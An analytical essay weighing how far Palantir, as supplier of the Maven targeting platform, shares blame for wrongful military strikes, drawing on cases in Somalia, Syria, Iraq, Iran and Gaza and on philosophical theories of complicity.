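Targeting software is involved in every step of a strike, while the bomb is involved in only one. A guided bomb that lands exactly on its coordinates has worked perfectly, even if the coordinates are those of a school. Its maker can make it more accurate and its blast smaller, but can't correct a mistake made before the aircraft took off. So the critics are right that the software helps to choose targets and a bomb or rifle doesn't, whether or not the law counts the software as a means of warfare.

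*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how computer-vision models, which learn to recognise objects from large numbers of pictures, put yellow boxes around possible targets in live video. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed the system data from 179 sources, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen a lot since. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next.

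Stanley has also shown how little effort it takes to nominate a target. Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death* quotes the instructions from the demonstration, "left click, right click, left click". Filling in a form by hand wouldn't make a strike any safer, so the ease of the process matters much less than what people do before they click.

Palantir may not have made the vision model that spotted the lorry. Several contractors, initially led by the Pentagon, worked on Maven's vision models, while Palantir built the platform that displays the results and lets users act on them. The platform's language features have run on Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic. So even where AI did pick the target, it may be wrong to call it Palantir's AI.

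People could have very little to do after approving a target. After talking with Palantir representatives in May 2026, Rozouvan reported in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that parts of Palantir's platform can connect the sensor to the weapon once an operator approves the target. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved a target and passed on the details by phone or tablet. A person still makes the decision, but that approval is nearly the only human check on the strike.

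### Didn't maps and analysts always do this?

On one view, Maven is just a faster staff officer, doing what people with maps, radar and typed target lists did before it.

CSIS provides some good evidence for this view, probably unintentionally. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American cell that handled urgent targets had more than 2,000 staff. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched its performance with about 20 people and the Maven Smart System. People usually cite this comparison to praise the software, but it only makes sense if the 20 people and their software did the same job as the 2,000.

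Computer assistance isn't new either. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told PBS that armed forces have used AI since the 1960s, though until recently each model did a narrow task with data for that task. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, had gathered the radar data and displayed it to the officers who decided to fire. Lockheed Martin, a conventional arms maker, now makes Aegis.

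More of the judgement in a strike now comes with the product. An officer using an old radar set has to work out what each blip is, whereas a vision model labels the objects in an image and the platform then suggests how to attack them. In 2003 people inside the armed forces did most of that work, and their commanders could question them about it. Their mistakes also varied, but a model that confuses water tankers with fuel tankers will do so for everyone who uses it. However, an engineer can correct the model once for every user, while retraining 2,000 analysts takes years.

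These differences between targeting software and a rifle are real, but they don't neatly separate software firms from arms makers. An objection to products that interpret the battlefield would also apply to Aegis, which a conventional arms maker builds.

### What armies do with the time they save

Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. If software did all the gathering, an analyst could spend about 33 times as long analysing each target, which would probably save civilians. The analyst could instead spend the same time on each target as before and get through about 33 times as many. That would multiply strikes, and more civilians would die even if each strike were no more dangerous than before.

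A third option for armies is to employ fewer analysts, as the 18th Airborne Corps did in its exercises. CSIS thinks the system can speed up decisions without losing rigour. That may be true, but the exercise results are poor evidence for it. An exercise can measure how quickly a cell works, but it puts no civilians at risk, so it can't show whether faster decisions would harm more of them.

Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, according to Vice Admiral Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced vision models for the system. His claim is reported in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) by Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths in war. If a cell of 20 people shared those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be plenty for a tank in an open field, and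 many of the decisions will be to leave something alone, but it is very little time to assess a house.

Israel's war in Gaza is a worse example, though the software isn't Palantir's. A system called Lavender at one stage marked 37,000 people as potential targets because of apparent links to Hamas. One Israeli intelligence source said they spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except "a stamp of approval". Fortune (2024) reported claims by such sources that the army routinely used unguided bombs on these people because it considered them low-value targets, which killed more civilians. It concluded that the result depends on how many civilian deaths the users will accept, which seems right, since Lavender could have produced the same list for an army that spent a day checking each name.

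Speed can also protect civilians. If a rocket launcher is about to fire on a town, an army that takes three hours to find it will be too late to protect the people there, and an army that can't find it at all may shell the whole area. But this argument applies to urgent targets, not to a building that has stood in the same place for years.

### How accurate are the detections?

The early models were inaccurate. *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites Katrina Manson, a journalist whose book *Project Maven* came out in 2026, as writing that their accuracy fell below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. Airwars gives a similar figure for desert such as western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly, and adds that snow, dense foliage and decoys also cause problems. AI has improved greatly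 since Maven began, and CSIS reports that the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of how accurate today's models are.

Accuracy figures are also hard to interpret, because a single figure doesn't separate missed targets from false alarms. A model that misses a tank is bad for the army, but one that mistakes something else for a target puts civilians in danger.

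Even a good model can produce many false alarms. Suppose a region has 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. A model that spots 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of the others would be right about 95% of all the vehicles. But it would flag 90 military vehicles and 495 civilian ones, so about 85% of its detections would be false alarms. An analyst who expects this can still produce a good list of targets by rejecting most of the detections, but can't if they have learned to trust the model.

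Errors can also build up from one step to the next, as Khlaaf said of military AI in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, an interview about a joint report by AI Now and Airwars. If four algorithms in a row were each right 95% of the time, and their mistakes were unrelated, all four would be right only about 81% of the time. But good analysts catch mistakes by combining sources. If a camera seems to show a rocket launcher but the phone on board belongs to a well driller, someone should look again. More data removes errors if someone compares the sources, and adds them if people just pass the result along.

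Even perfect detection would only establish that a vehicle is there. It wouldn't establish who is inside.

### The van at Barisha

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. A farm labourer called Barakat was about 300 metres away, on his way home from an olive press with two friends. Most of the American surveillance was focused on the compound. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on Manson's book, reports that Maven's software detected the men's vehicle, which human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed Barakat's friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

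The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after the broadcaster NPR investigated, and never released the results.

If this account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was to treat that vehicle as a threat. The commander might have made the same mistake if a drone operator had spotted the van. But nobody had spotted it, and without Maven the three men would probably have got home. Better detection can therefore put civilians in danger if an army can find more things than it can identify. This is a single case, and people outside the military don't know whether the same software also spotted real fighters that night. The case doesn't settle who deserves the blame for the attack, but the software's contribution to it was much more specific than a rifle factory's.

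A strike in Iraq shows how hard it is to collect more cases like this. On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three people at an American base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that month that machine learning had helped identify the targets. One strike hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military accepted that it had killed him and sent his family a letter of condolence.

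When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI was the source of the error, a Central Command spokesperson said there was no indication that anyone had used it in the targeting, but then added that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described. Palantir usually cites its software's detailed logs as a defence against misuse. If the logs are as good as the company suggests, the military should be able to answer such questions, and they are a weak safeguard if it can't.

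### Somalia before and after Maven

Somalia is the one place where anyone has tried to compare civilian deaths before and after Maven. Manson reported that its vision models arrived at Baledogle airbase, where American special forces had a base, in December 2017. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in the country since 2007, so it could compare the two years before that date with the two years after. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, published the analysis with Airwars and The Intercept. Bot Mutiny's summary gives these figures:

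| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | × 2.39 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | × 3.16 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | × 1.32 |
| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | × 1.4 or so |

Civilian deaths rose 3.16-fold because the number of strikes rose 2.39-fold and the average number of deaths per strike rose 1.32-fold. If strikes had stayed as deadly as before, 153 of them would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 extra deaths came from launching more strikes, and about 19 from strikes being deadlier on average.

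The increase in deadliness, from 1 in 7 strikes (about 9 of 64) to 1 in 5 (about 31 of 153), could easily be luck. If the rate at which strikes went wrong had not changed, a gap at least that wide would still appear roughly a quarter of the time. The increase in the number of strikes is much too large to be luck.

Maven may have contributed to that increase, since it is meant to find more targets faster. But looser rules for strikes were another obvious cause. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". This relaxed the requirement that American forces there be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. These changes would probably lead to more strikes and more deaths per strike, and the figures show both. The "before" period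 also includes the first months of the looser rules, so it doesn't reflect only the old policy.

Later strike counts suggest that policy matters a lot. According to Common Dreams, the United States launched 48 strikes in Somalia during Barack Obama's eight years as president and 63 in 2019 alone, under Trump. Under Joe Biden it launched 51 in four years, even though Maven was expanding throughout his presidency, so the software alone did not keep the number of strikes high. After returning to office, Trump lifted restrictions on strikes outside declared combat zones, and the number reached 124 in 2025, according to *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026).

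Maven may still have contributed to the deaths. Permission to strike has no effect without targets, and software that supplies targets is less dangerous when the rules are strict, so Maven and the looser rules could have increased deaths together. The figures are also consistent with Maven having saved lives. For example, the looser rules alone might have made each strike 60% deadlier, and Maven might have reduced that increase to 32%. We can't tell from the totals without knowing which strikes used Maven, and the Pentagon rarely discloses that.

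The casualty data has problems too. According to an article on Hiiraan Online, Airwars includes alleged strikes quite broadly, which helps to expose covert American attacks but risks counting other countries' strikes as American. The minimum figures for the two periods add up to 104 deaths, yet Common Dreams, citing Airwars, gave a minimum of 92 for the whole campaign since 2007. The totals presumably use different sets of allegations or different versions of the data, but the gap is a reason not to rely on small changes.

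Official casualty figures are no more reliable. In 2018 US Africa Command tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties in Somalia and found two credible, according to a document that The Intercept (2019) obtained. The command may also have been counting every military-age man it killed as a combatant, according to the document and a former special forces commander.

On 1 April 2018, four months into the "after" period, an American strike in Somalia killed a woman and a child. Africa Command announced that it had killed "five terrorists" and no civilians. The Mail & Guardian reported that a secret military inquiry blamed faulty intelligence and rushed, imprecise targeting. Maven may have been in use and failed to prevent the mistake. If it wasn't in use, the death toll for the period includes at least some deaths unrelated to the software.

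The Somali figures are weak evidence about the platform that Palantir sells now, because they reflect an early and probably poor version of Maven. The models arrived in December 2017, before Palantir was involved. Google was the programme's early technology partner, and Palantir took its place after Google withdrew in 2018 following protests by its employees.

Shabibi is right that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia. The headline about deaths rising when the military "implemented AI" is also accurate, but it could lead readers to conclude that AI caused the rise, which the article doesn't claim.

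Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars, and Manson wrote that the risks of "messing up weren't as high". This is troubling whatever the figures show, because the risks to Somalis were presumably as high as they would have been to anyone else. Conventional arms makers also like to prove their products in real wars, so trying out immature technology on people who can't easily complain is, if anything, a familiar wrong. But unlike a rifle that jams in testing, a bad detection mostly endangers people other than the user.

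### Iran and the school in Minab

The 2026 war against Iran was the first in which the United States used AI to select targets on a large scale. Stanley's figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days averages about 340 a day. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

Maven can "support" a strike in several ways. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes it combining intelligence about enemy positions, identifying the American unit best placed to strike, and proposing routes and munitions. It has no effect on whom a strike kills if commanders chose the target months before the war and used Maven only to see which aircraft had enough fuel, but a large effect if it picked the target out of thousands of detections an hour before the strike. A figure that counts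 both kinds of strike shows that Maven has become the American military's normal way of working, but not how many targets it found.

CSIS credits the system with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before it. That number must also depend on how many aircraft and missiles were within range. Still, the pace seems to have been new. Airwars found that far more sites were targeted in the first days of the war than in any recent American or Israeli campaign.

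On 28 February a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in south-eastern Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* puts the toll at an estimated 120 children. Iranian authorities have given figures between 155 and more than 175, most of them pupils and teachers. An initial American inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible. By July the Pentagon had not published a final conclusion.

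The Decoder summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation into how it happened. The United States had classified the building as part of a naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool wasn't connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years behind schedule. Planners reportedly used seven-year-old pictures. Hudson adds that the school had a public website with photographs of its pupils.

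Nobody outside the military knows whether Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target, moved it up a list, or only displayed a decision planners had already made. It is also unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this check on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

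Palantir's defenders can make a good argument from Minab. The note that would have saved the children was in a system that wasn't connected to the one where it was needed, and Palantir sells software that connects such systems. Some targeting experts suggested to the Los Angeles Times that software could also check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person for review. Such a check would be cheap and might well have worked here.

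But the American military already had Maven, with its scores of data sources, when it bombed the school. A map can mark a school as off limits only if someone has recorded that it is a school. Clean, fast software can make an old record look more reliable than it is by showing it on the same screen, in the same style, as a picture taken that morning.

Lawfare, a legal publication, argued that the real problem was the military's flawed process for selecting targets, with or without AI. That is probably right about this strike, since the database was out of date long before language models were involved. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran Project Maven in its early years, similarly told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for failing to verify intelligence. He said targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

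Shanahan's point makes it harder to separate the software from the process. An army short of trained targeting staff has a strong reason to buy software that lets 20 people do the work of 2,000. Once it has the software, it has less reason to train anyone. If the pace of the first day helps explain why nobody checked the school, which had its own website, then Maven may be partly responsible for the Minab strike even if no algorithm suggested the school as a target.

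### The same promise, made for bombs

A Palantir spokesperson told Shabibi that Maven's technology is critical to deterrence, avoiding wars and "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The company now puts this argument near the centre of its sales effort, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

Deterrence could matter most, because preventing one war would save more civilians than any improvement in targeting, but its effect is very hard to test. Software that lets a government strike 1,000 targets in a day may frighten its enemies into keeping the peace, but it may also lead the government to expect a quick, cheap war.

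The argument that targeting software can protect civilians during a war is easier to assess, and its logic is sound. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) drew on thousands of incidents from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to identify how strikes come to harm civilians. In one, a pilot matched information about a threat to the wrong place and attacked it, although civilians and friendly forces were there. A system that showed the threat and the friendly forces on one map could catch that kind of mistake. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that some people see AI as a way to reduce civilian casualties, while others insist that it can't replace professional judgement.

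There is no public evidence that this has happened. Palantir's statement gave no figures. The hundredfold saving in staff, the tenfold rise in targets and the doubling of users every six months all measure output, not civilian casualties. Secrecy explains some of the gap, but the Pentagon would have good reason to publish any data showing that strikes with Maven kill fewer civilians than similar strikes without it.

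The hope that new technology will make war less bloody is older than targeting software. After the First World War, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, enthusiasts for air power hoped it would make combat less bloody than it had been in the trenches. Guided bombs later revived the hope, and Halpern and Snider defended arms makers by arguing that greater precision should mean fewer civilian deaths. The bombs did fulfil the hope in one respect, since a single guided bomb on one house does far less damage than the dozens or hundreds of unguided bombs an air force would once have dropped to be sure of hitting it.

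The American air wars in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan were not as clean as people had hoped. In a 2021 New York Times investigation, reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, Azmat Khan used the military's own documents to show a pattern of flawed intelligence, faulty targeting and years of civilian deaths. In July 2016, for example, special forces bombed what they took for three Islamic State staging areas near the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar and reported killing 85 fighters, but they had hit houses.

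Precision bombs solved the problem of missing the target, but they can still be aimed at the wrong place. Palantir is offering to fix this second problem, and if its software works, it should prevent mistakes that no improvement to a bomb could. But the history of precision bombing is a reason for caution about total civilian harm. When each strike seems less harmful to civilians, commanders can justify strikes they would once have ruled out, and the additional strikes can cancel out the reduction in harm per strike.

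Somalia would now be a good place to study whether targeting software spares civilians, because the software is far better than in 2017 and there are many more strikes to examine. DeCamp (2026) reported in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that Africa Command had launched at least 104 strikes there in 2026 by the start of December. But the command stopped sharing its casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025.

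## How much blame does a supplier share for what its customer does?

Even if targeting software makes wrongful strikes rarer, some will still happen, and suppliers will have helped the army carry them out. One party's blame doesn't shrink because another is also to blame. An army that bombs a house without good reason is fully to blame, whoever sold it the bomb or the software, and the suppliers may be to blame as well.

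Philosophers disagree about what makes a helper complicit. Some say helpers are complicit if they take part in a joint project, while others say it depends on how much they contributed and what they knew. The choice between these views matters here because a software vendor embedded with its customer looks much more like a participant than a rifle factory does.

### Taking part in a joint project

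People usually assume that they are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and could control whether it happened. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that these assumptions excuse too many people. The blog post *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* describes how he applied this to the firebombing of Dresden in 1945. About 1,000 aircraft took part, with 8,000 crewmen. If 999 had flown, just as many people would have died, so every crewman could truthfully say that he made no difference. It would be absurd to conclude that none of them was accountable.

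Kutz instead proposes the Complicity Principle, which holds people accountable for what others do when they intentionally participate in the wrong, whatever difference they make to it. In his example, one person buys wine and another buys cheese, each for a picnic they will have together. Afterwards both can say "we had a picnic", and in the same sense every crewman can say "we bombed Dresden".

This principle would defeat the inconsequence argument, since it no longer matters whether someone else would have made the sale. But it applies only to suppliers who take part. In one of Kutz's examples, bank robbers buy a shotgun from a dealer who should have checked the customer's police record but didn't. The robbers' driver knows that he is taking part in a robbery, but not that it is a bank robbery. The driver is clearly one of the people who robbed the bank, but it sounds odd to include the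 dealer, who only wanted to sell a gun. A rifle maker who only delivers the rifles is much like the dealer. A vendor whose staff work alongside an army, without knowing exactly what it will attack next, is more like the driver.

Kutz also applied the principle to people far from any violence. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, discusses Kutz's example of Miriam, a pacifist who works in a university laboratory on technology that will probably be used in weapons. The US Defense Department pays for the research. Miriam says she only works in the lab. Kutz replied that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, and that she couldn't really believe her own excuse.

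Pauer-Studer objects that some people could believe it because they are very good at deceiving themselves. Complicity shouldn't depend on how uncomfortable someone feels. Pauer-Studer would ask instead whether a person's account of their job is coherent, given the rules and aims of the institution they work in. This is a better test for companies too, since they don't have feelings. "We only supply tools" is a coherent description of a firm that ships rifles, but a much less coherent one of a firm whose engineers help an army decide how to rank its targets.

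Other philosophers reject Kutz's principle. John Gardner argued in *Complicity and causality* that nobody can be an accomplice to a wrong without making a difference to it. That seems too strict. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, imagines a villain who asks local criminals for donations to hire an assassin. Hundreds give, and the villain raises far more than the assassin charges. No single donation made a difference, but it is hard to believe that every donor is innocent.

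A more useful criticism for this topic is that Kutz blurs the distinction Lepora and Goodin draw between participating in a wrong, which means joining in and doing one's part, and contributing to it. Most suppliers contribute without joining in, so either Kutz's principle doesn't cover them or he has to stretch the idea of a joint project until it covers almost everyone. Miriam's case suggests that he stretches it.

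### A checklist for contributors

Lepora and Goodin (2013) were partly interested in humanitarian work, where feeding starving people can mean supplying the warlord who controls the road. Their book, *On Complicity and Compromise*, makes a helper's blame depend on how bad the wrong is, how responsible the helper is for contributing, how large the contribution is, and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purposes. Helpers are responsible in this sense only if they act voluntarily and know, or are in a position to know, that they are contributing to a wrong.

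*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, puts these together in a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes a lot to the robbery but has no responsibility for it, so the teller's blame is zero. A helper who doesn't share the robbers' purposes can still be to blame, because the first half of the sum is enough. And because the factors multiply, moderate differences in each can produce a large difference in blame. Suppose two firms supply the same wrongful campaign and neither wants it. One scores 0.4 for responsibility and 0.2 for contribution, and the other scores 0.8 and 0.6. The second firm deserves six times as much blame, although it scores only twice as high on responsibility and three times as high on contribution. Nobody can measure blame this precisely,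 but the structure seems right, because a supplier that both knows more and does more deserves much more blame than one that only does more.

Several things affect the size of a contribution, including how necessary it was, how close it came to the wrong, whether the helper could reverse it, and whether the helper had a part in the planning. The four cases from earlier assume the same customer and the same harm, so the badness of the wrong is the same in each. Suppose also that every supplier was free to refuse. The remaining factors come out roughly as follows:

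| | One-off rifle sale | Supported aircraft | Standalone software | Embedded software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the supplier can know while still helping** | Only a forecast | News reports and what customers tell it | Only a forecast | News reports, and perhaps what its own staff see |
| **How much the army needs it** | Little, if rivals sell similar rifles | A great deal, since aircraft need parts to fly | Some, since analysts could do the work more slowly | More, if the army has built its routine around it |
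| **Time between the supplier's last act and the attack** | Often years | Weeks or months | Often years | Possibly hours |
| **Ability to stop helping** | None | Good, though spare parts take time to run out | None | Good, and possibly immediate |
| **Part in planning the attack** | None | Very little | Its rules help to rank targets | Its rules help to rank targets, and its staff may adjust them |

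Targeting software is less necessary than aircraft. An air force can't bomb anything without aircraft, but armies chose targets for decades without Maven, using far more people. Lepora and Goodin call a contribution essential if the wrong would not have happened without it in any similar situation. Smuggling a rifle past security to an assassin is essential to the murder, while a back-up assassin is only potentially essential. Targeting software is rarely essential to a war, but it can be essential to a particular strike. If the account of the van at Barisha is right, the American force would not have noticed the men without the software.

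The two software sales score higher than both hardware sales only on planning. On the table's other criteria, the embedded software and the supported aircraft stand out, because their suppliers stay involved after the sale and so can learn what the customer is doing and stop helping. Most of what makes Palantir seem more complicit than a rifle maker therefore also applies to Lockheed Martin.

A firm that can't take back its help runs a bigger risk when it sells, as a country does when it sends rifles to rebels. If a firm could stop helping and doesn't, it has less excuse for what its customer does later. A vendor that cites its power to withdraw as a reason to trust it must also be willing to consider using that power.

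A supplier that helps plan a wrong could also be a co-principal in it rather than an accomplice. Lepora and Goodin's précis of their book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), describes co-principals as parties who commit a wrong together and each bear full responsibility for it. In its example, consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are co-principals.

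That standard is hard to meet, because the consultants have adopted the regime's plan as their own. An engineer who repairs a data feed for an army that later bombs the wrong house has not done this. But if an officer asks for a longer target list, and the engineer lowers the score at which the software adds a person to it, knowing that many of the new names will be civilians, the engineer is helping to carry out the wrong. People who make aircraft parts are rarely in a position to do that.

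Palantir's way of working makes such situations possible. Nabeel Qureshi, who worked there for eight years, wrote in *Reflections on Palantir* that "forward deployed" engineers typically spent three or four days a week at the customer's offices and built software for its particular problem. His example is a year at an Airbus factory in Toulouse, not at a military headquarters.

### Does a subscription turn foresight into intention?

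Critics could build an argument on the difference between Christensen's exporter, whose plan has succeeded at the sale, and a vendor that needs its contract renewed:

1. A firm intends whatever its plan needs in order to succeed.
2. The vendor plans to win a renewal, and it needs the army to use the software for that.
3. So the vendor intends the army to use the software.
4. The army's use of the software includes wrongful strikes.
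5. So the vendor intends wrongful strikes.

If this argument worked, it would matter a lot, because the vendor would share the wrongdoer's purpose. The first three steps are roughly right. An army might renew software it hardly uses, as insurance or because switching is expensive, but vendors can't count on that.

The argument fails at the last step, because renewal requires the army to use the system but not to use it wrongfully. A bus company needs its buses to run and knows that over the years a few will crash, but it doesn't intend the crashes. The usual test of intention is whether the plan would have failed if the bad effect hadn't happened. If a targeting system had led to exactly the same strikes on enemy forces and no civilian deaths, the army would have been at least as likely to renew. The vendor might have found renewal easier, with no inquiries and no protesters outside its offices.

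Ammunition makers also profit from the use of their products, and more directly. Suppose an army pays $50 million a year for targeting software and $3,000 for each artillery shell. It fires 10,000 shells in a quiet year and 500,000 in a year of war. The shell maker's sales rise from $30 million to $1.5 billion, while the software vendor still gets $50 million until its contract comes up for renewal. The vendor would gain more from war if it charged by the user or by the strike, but it would then be in the same position as the shell maker. Any ethical problem with profiting from use therefore applied to conventional arms makers before it applied to software firms.

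The argument does succeed where the customer is paying for the wrong itself. Bazargan-Forward describes someone who gives an armed robber a gun in return for a quarter of the loot. The supplier's plan fails unless the robbery succeeds, so the supplier intends the robbery. Likewise, if a dictator's police buy software to find dissidents, and renew it because it finds them, the vendor's plan depends on the police finding dissidents. But the same is true of a firm that supplies the dictator's prisons with handcuffs and hopes for repeat orders. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends on what the customer is buying, not on whether it pays by subscription.

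In a harder case in between, an army might renew its software because 20 people can now approve hundreds of targets a day, and they might manage this only because nobody checks the targets properly. The vendor then needs the army to keep skipping the checks, though it doesn't need any civilian to die. Skipping the checks is wrong even when no innocent person is hurt, so a vendor that knew this was happening would come close to intending wrongdoing without intending harm. Accusing a real vendor of this requires evidence that the customer values being able to skip the checks. Evidence that the customer likes speed isn't enough, since the software may save time by gathering data, which is harmless.

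Renewal matters more because of what the vendor knows by then. A rifle maker has to be judged on what it could predict on the day of the sale, but a software vendor decides again at each renewal, when it may have years of evidence about the customer. Aksenova (2021), in *Three Potential Problems of Establishing Corporate Facilitation under the Rome Statute*, argues that a firm can act for money and still have the purpose of assisting a crime, because people can have more than one purpose. On this view, renewing contracts with a customer that keeps committing crimes can be evidence that the firm consciously chose to contribute. This claim is more modest and more plausible than the five-step argument, though consciously choosing to keep supplying an army is not the same as wanting the crimes.

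*Neutral Business Assistance and the Limits of Complicity Under International Criminal Law* (Hajdin, 2024) adds that a long relationship can do harm that a single sale doesn't. The main example is a lawsuit that accused the food companies Nestlé and Cargill of buying cocoa for years from farms that used child slaves, while giving the farmers money, supplies and training. Each act might look harmless or even helpful on its own, but together they could show the farmers that they would face no consequences for using slaves. An army that bombs carelessly may learn the same thing if its suppliers renew every contract on time, but this applies to its aircraft and ammunition suppliers as well as its software vendor.

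### "We supply tools, and customers decide"

In April 2025, Courtney Bowman, Palantir's head of privacy and civil liberties, replied to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, which had asked the company to respond to articles about Gaza in The Cradle and The Nation. Bowman wrote that Palantir builds its software to ensure that the relevant experts ultimately make the most consequential decisions, especially those that affect people's lives (Palantir, 2025).

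In the letter, Palantir confirmed that it had worked in Israel before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and had announced a partnership with the Israeli defence ministry, which Bloomberg reported in January 2024. It said it was proud to support Israeli defence and national security missions. It denied developing the Gospel, targeting software that the Israeli army has reportedly used in Gaza, or having any involvement with Lavender, the system that marked thousands of people as potential targets. It also said its TITAN ground stations had no connection to its work in the region.

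The accusations went much further. In passages that Palantir quoted, The Cradle called the company complicit in an ongoing genocide and suggested that it might be testing its AI on civilians in Gaza. The Nation claimed that Palantir's targeting capabilities had allowed Israel to hit three clearly marked aid vehicles. It also discussed an investigation of Lavender that didn't name Palantir, and reasoned that the systems seemed to be in the same category as Palantir's. That similarity is very weak evidence of Palantir's involvement, because two companies can sell the same kind of product.

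Palantir's denial about the Gospel and Lavender is specific, and anyone who still attributes them to the company should provide evidence. Palantir said that both systems pre-date its partnership with the ministry, but it had also worked in Israel before the partnership, so the dates alone don't rule out its involvement. More importantly, Palantir didn't name the programmes that it does support, which might help choose targets or only track supplies. On the checklist, its contribution to any wrongful strike in Gaza could be anywhere from zero to large, and outsiders can't tell how large it was.

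Palantir also objected that the writers treated genocide as an established fact when it was "a contested and unadjudicated matter". But a supplier can be complicit in a much smaller wrong than genocide. If an army kills a family because an officer spent 20 seconds checking a name, a supplier that knowingly helped with that strike could be complicit whatever a court decides about the war.

Even if Palantir is right about every fact, the defence that customers make the decisions is weak. Someone else decides in every case of complicity, since otherwise the helper would be the wrongdoer. Bazargan-Forward compares a man who asks a friend to kill his enemy, expecting a 60% chance that the friend will do it, with a man who builds a killing machine that works 60% of the time. If the enemy dies, both men are liable for the same reason, although only the first death depended on another person's free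 choice. Unlike these men, an ordinary supplier doesn't want anyone dead, but the comparison still shows that another person's choice isn't an excuse in itself.

Palantir has taken a more demanding view elsewhere. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Palantir response to the use of generative AI in conflict contexts* quotes the company as calling AI "a tool among other tools". But Palantir also accepted in that response that firms whose technology contributes to the use of force have a responsibility to confront the ethical concerns it raises, and that this matters more the deeper the technology is embedded in important decisions. That is close to what the checklist implies, though a duty to confront ethical concerns is lighter than a share of the blame. In the 2025 letter, Palantir also called improving the US military's ability to win wars "a moral good". A company that takes credit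 for its customers' victories can't reasonably call itself just a toolmaker when they do something terrible.

Critics worry that AI gives everyone an excuse. Radeljić (2026) argues in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* that AI scatters responsibility among software designers, data engineers, military controllers and politicians, so that none of them fully owns the decision. This is a real danger in practice, because investigators may be unable to find out who did what. But scattered responsibility isn't a good excuse, because the checklist applies to each person separately and one person's guilt doesn't reduce another's.

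Conventional arms makers more often say that the state licensed the sale. In one way this is a better defence than Palantir's claim that the customer decided, because a licence usually comes from a government other than the buyer's, while Palantir's claim relies on the judgement of the army accused of wrongdoing. The advantage disappears when a firm sells to its own government, which is then both buyer and approver. Palantir and Lockheed Martin both do much of their business this way.

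Aksenova argues that a company with a licence still has to do its own checks, because the licence can cover deliveries over months or years and the buyer's conduct may change in that time. This applies even more strongly to embedded software, which may gain new features after the licence is granted, while a rifle delivered two years later is still the rifle the government approved.

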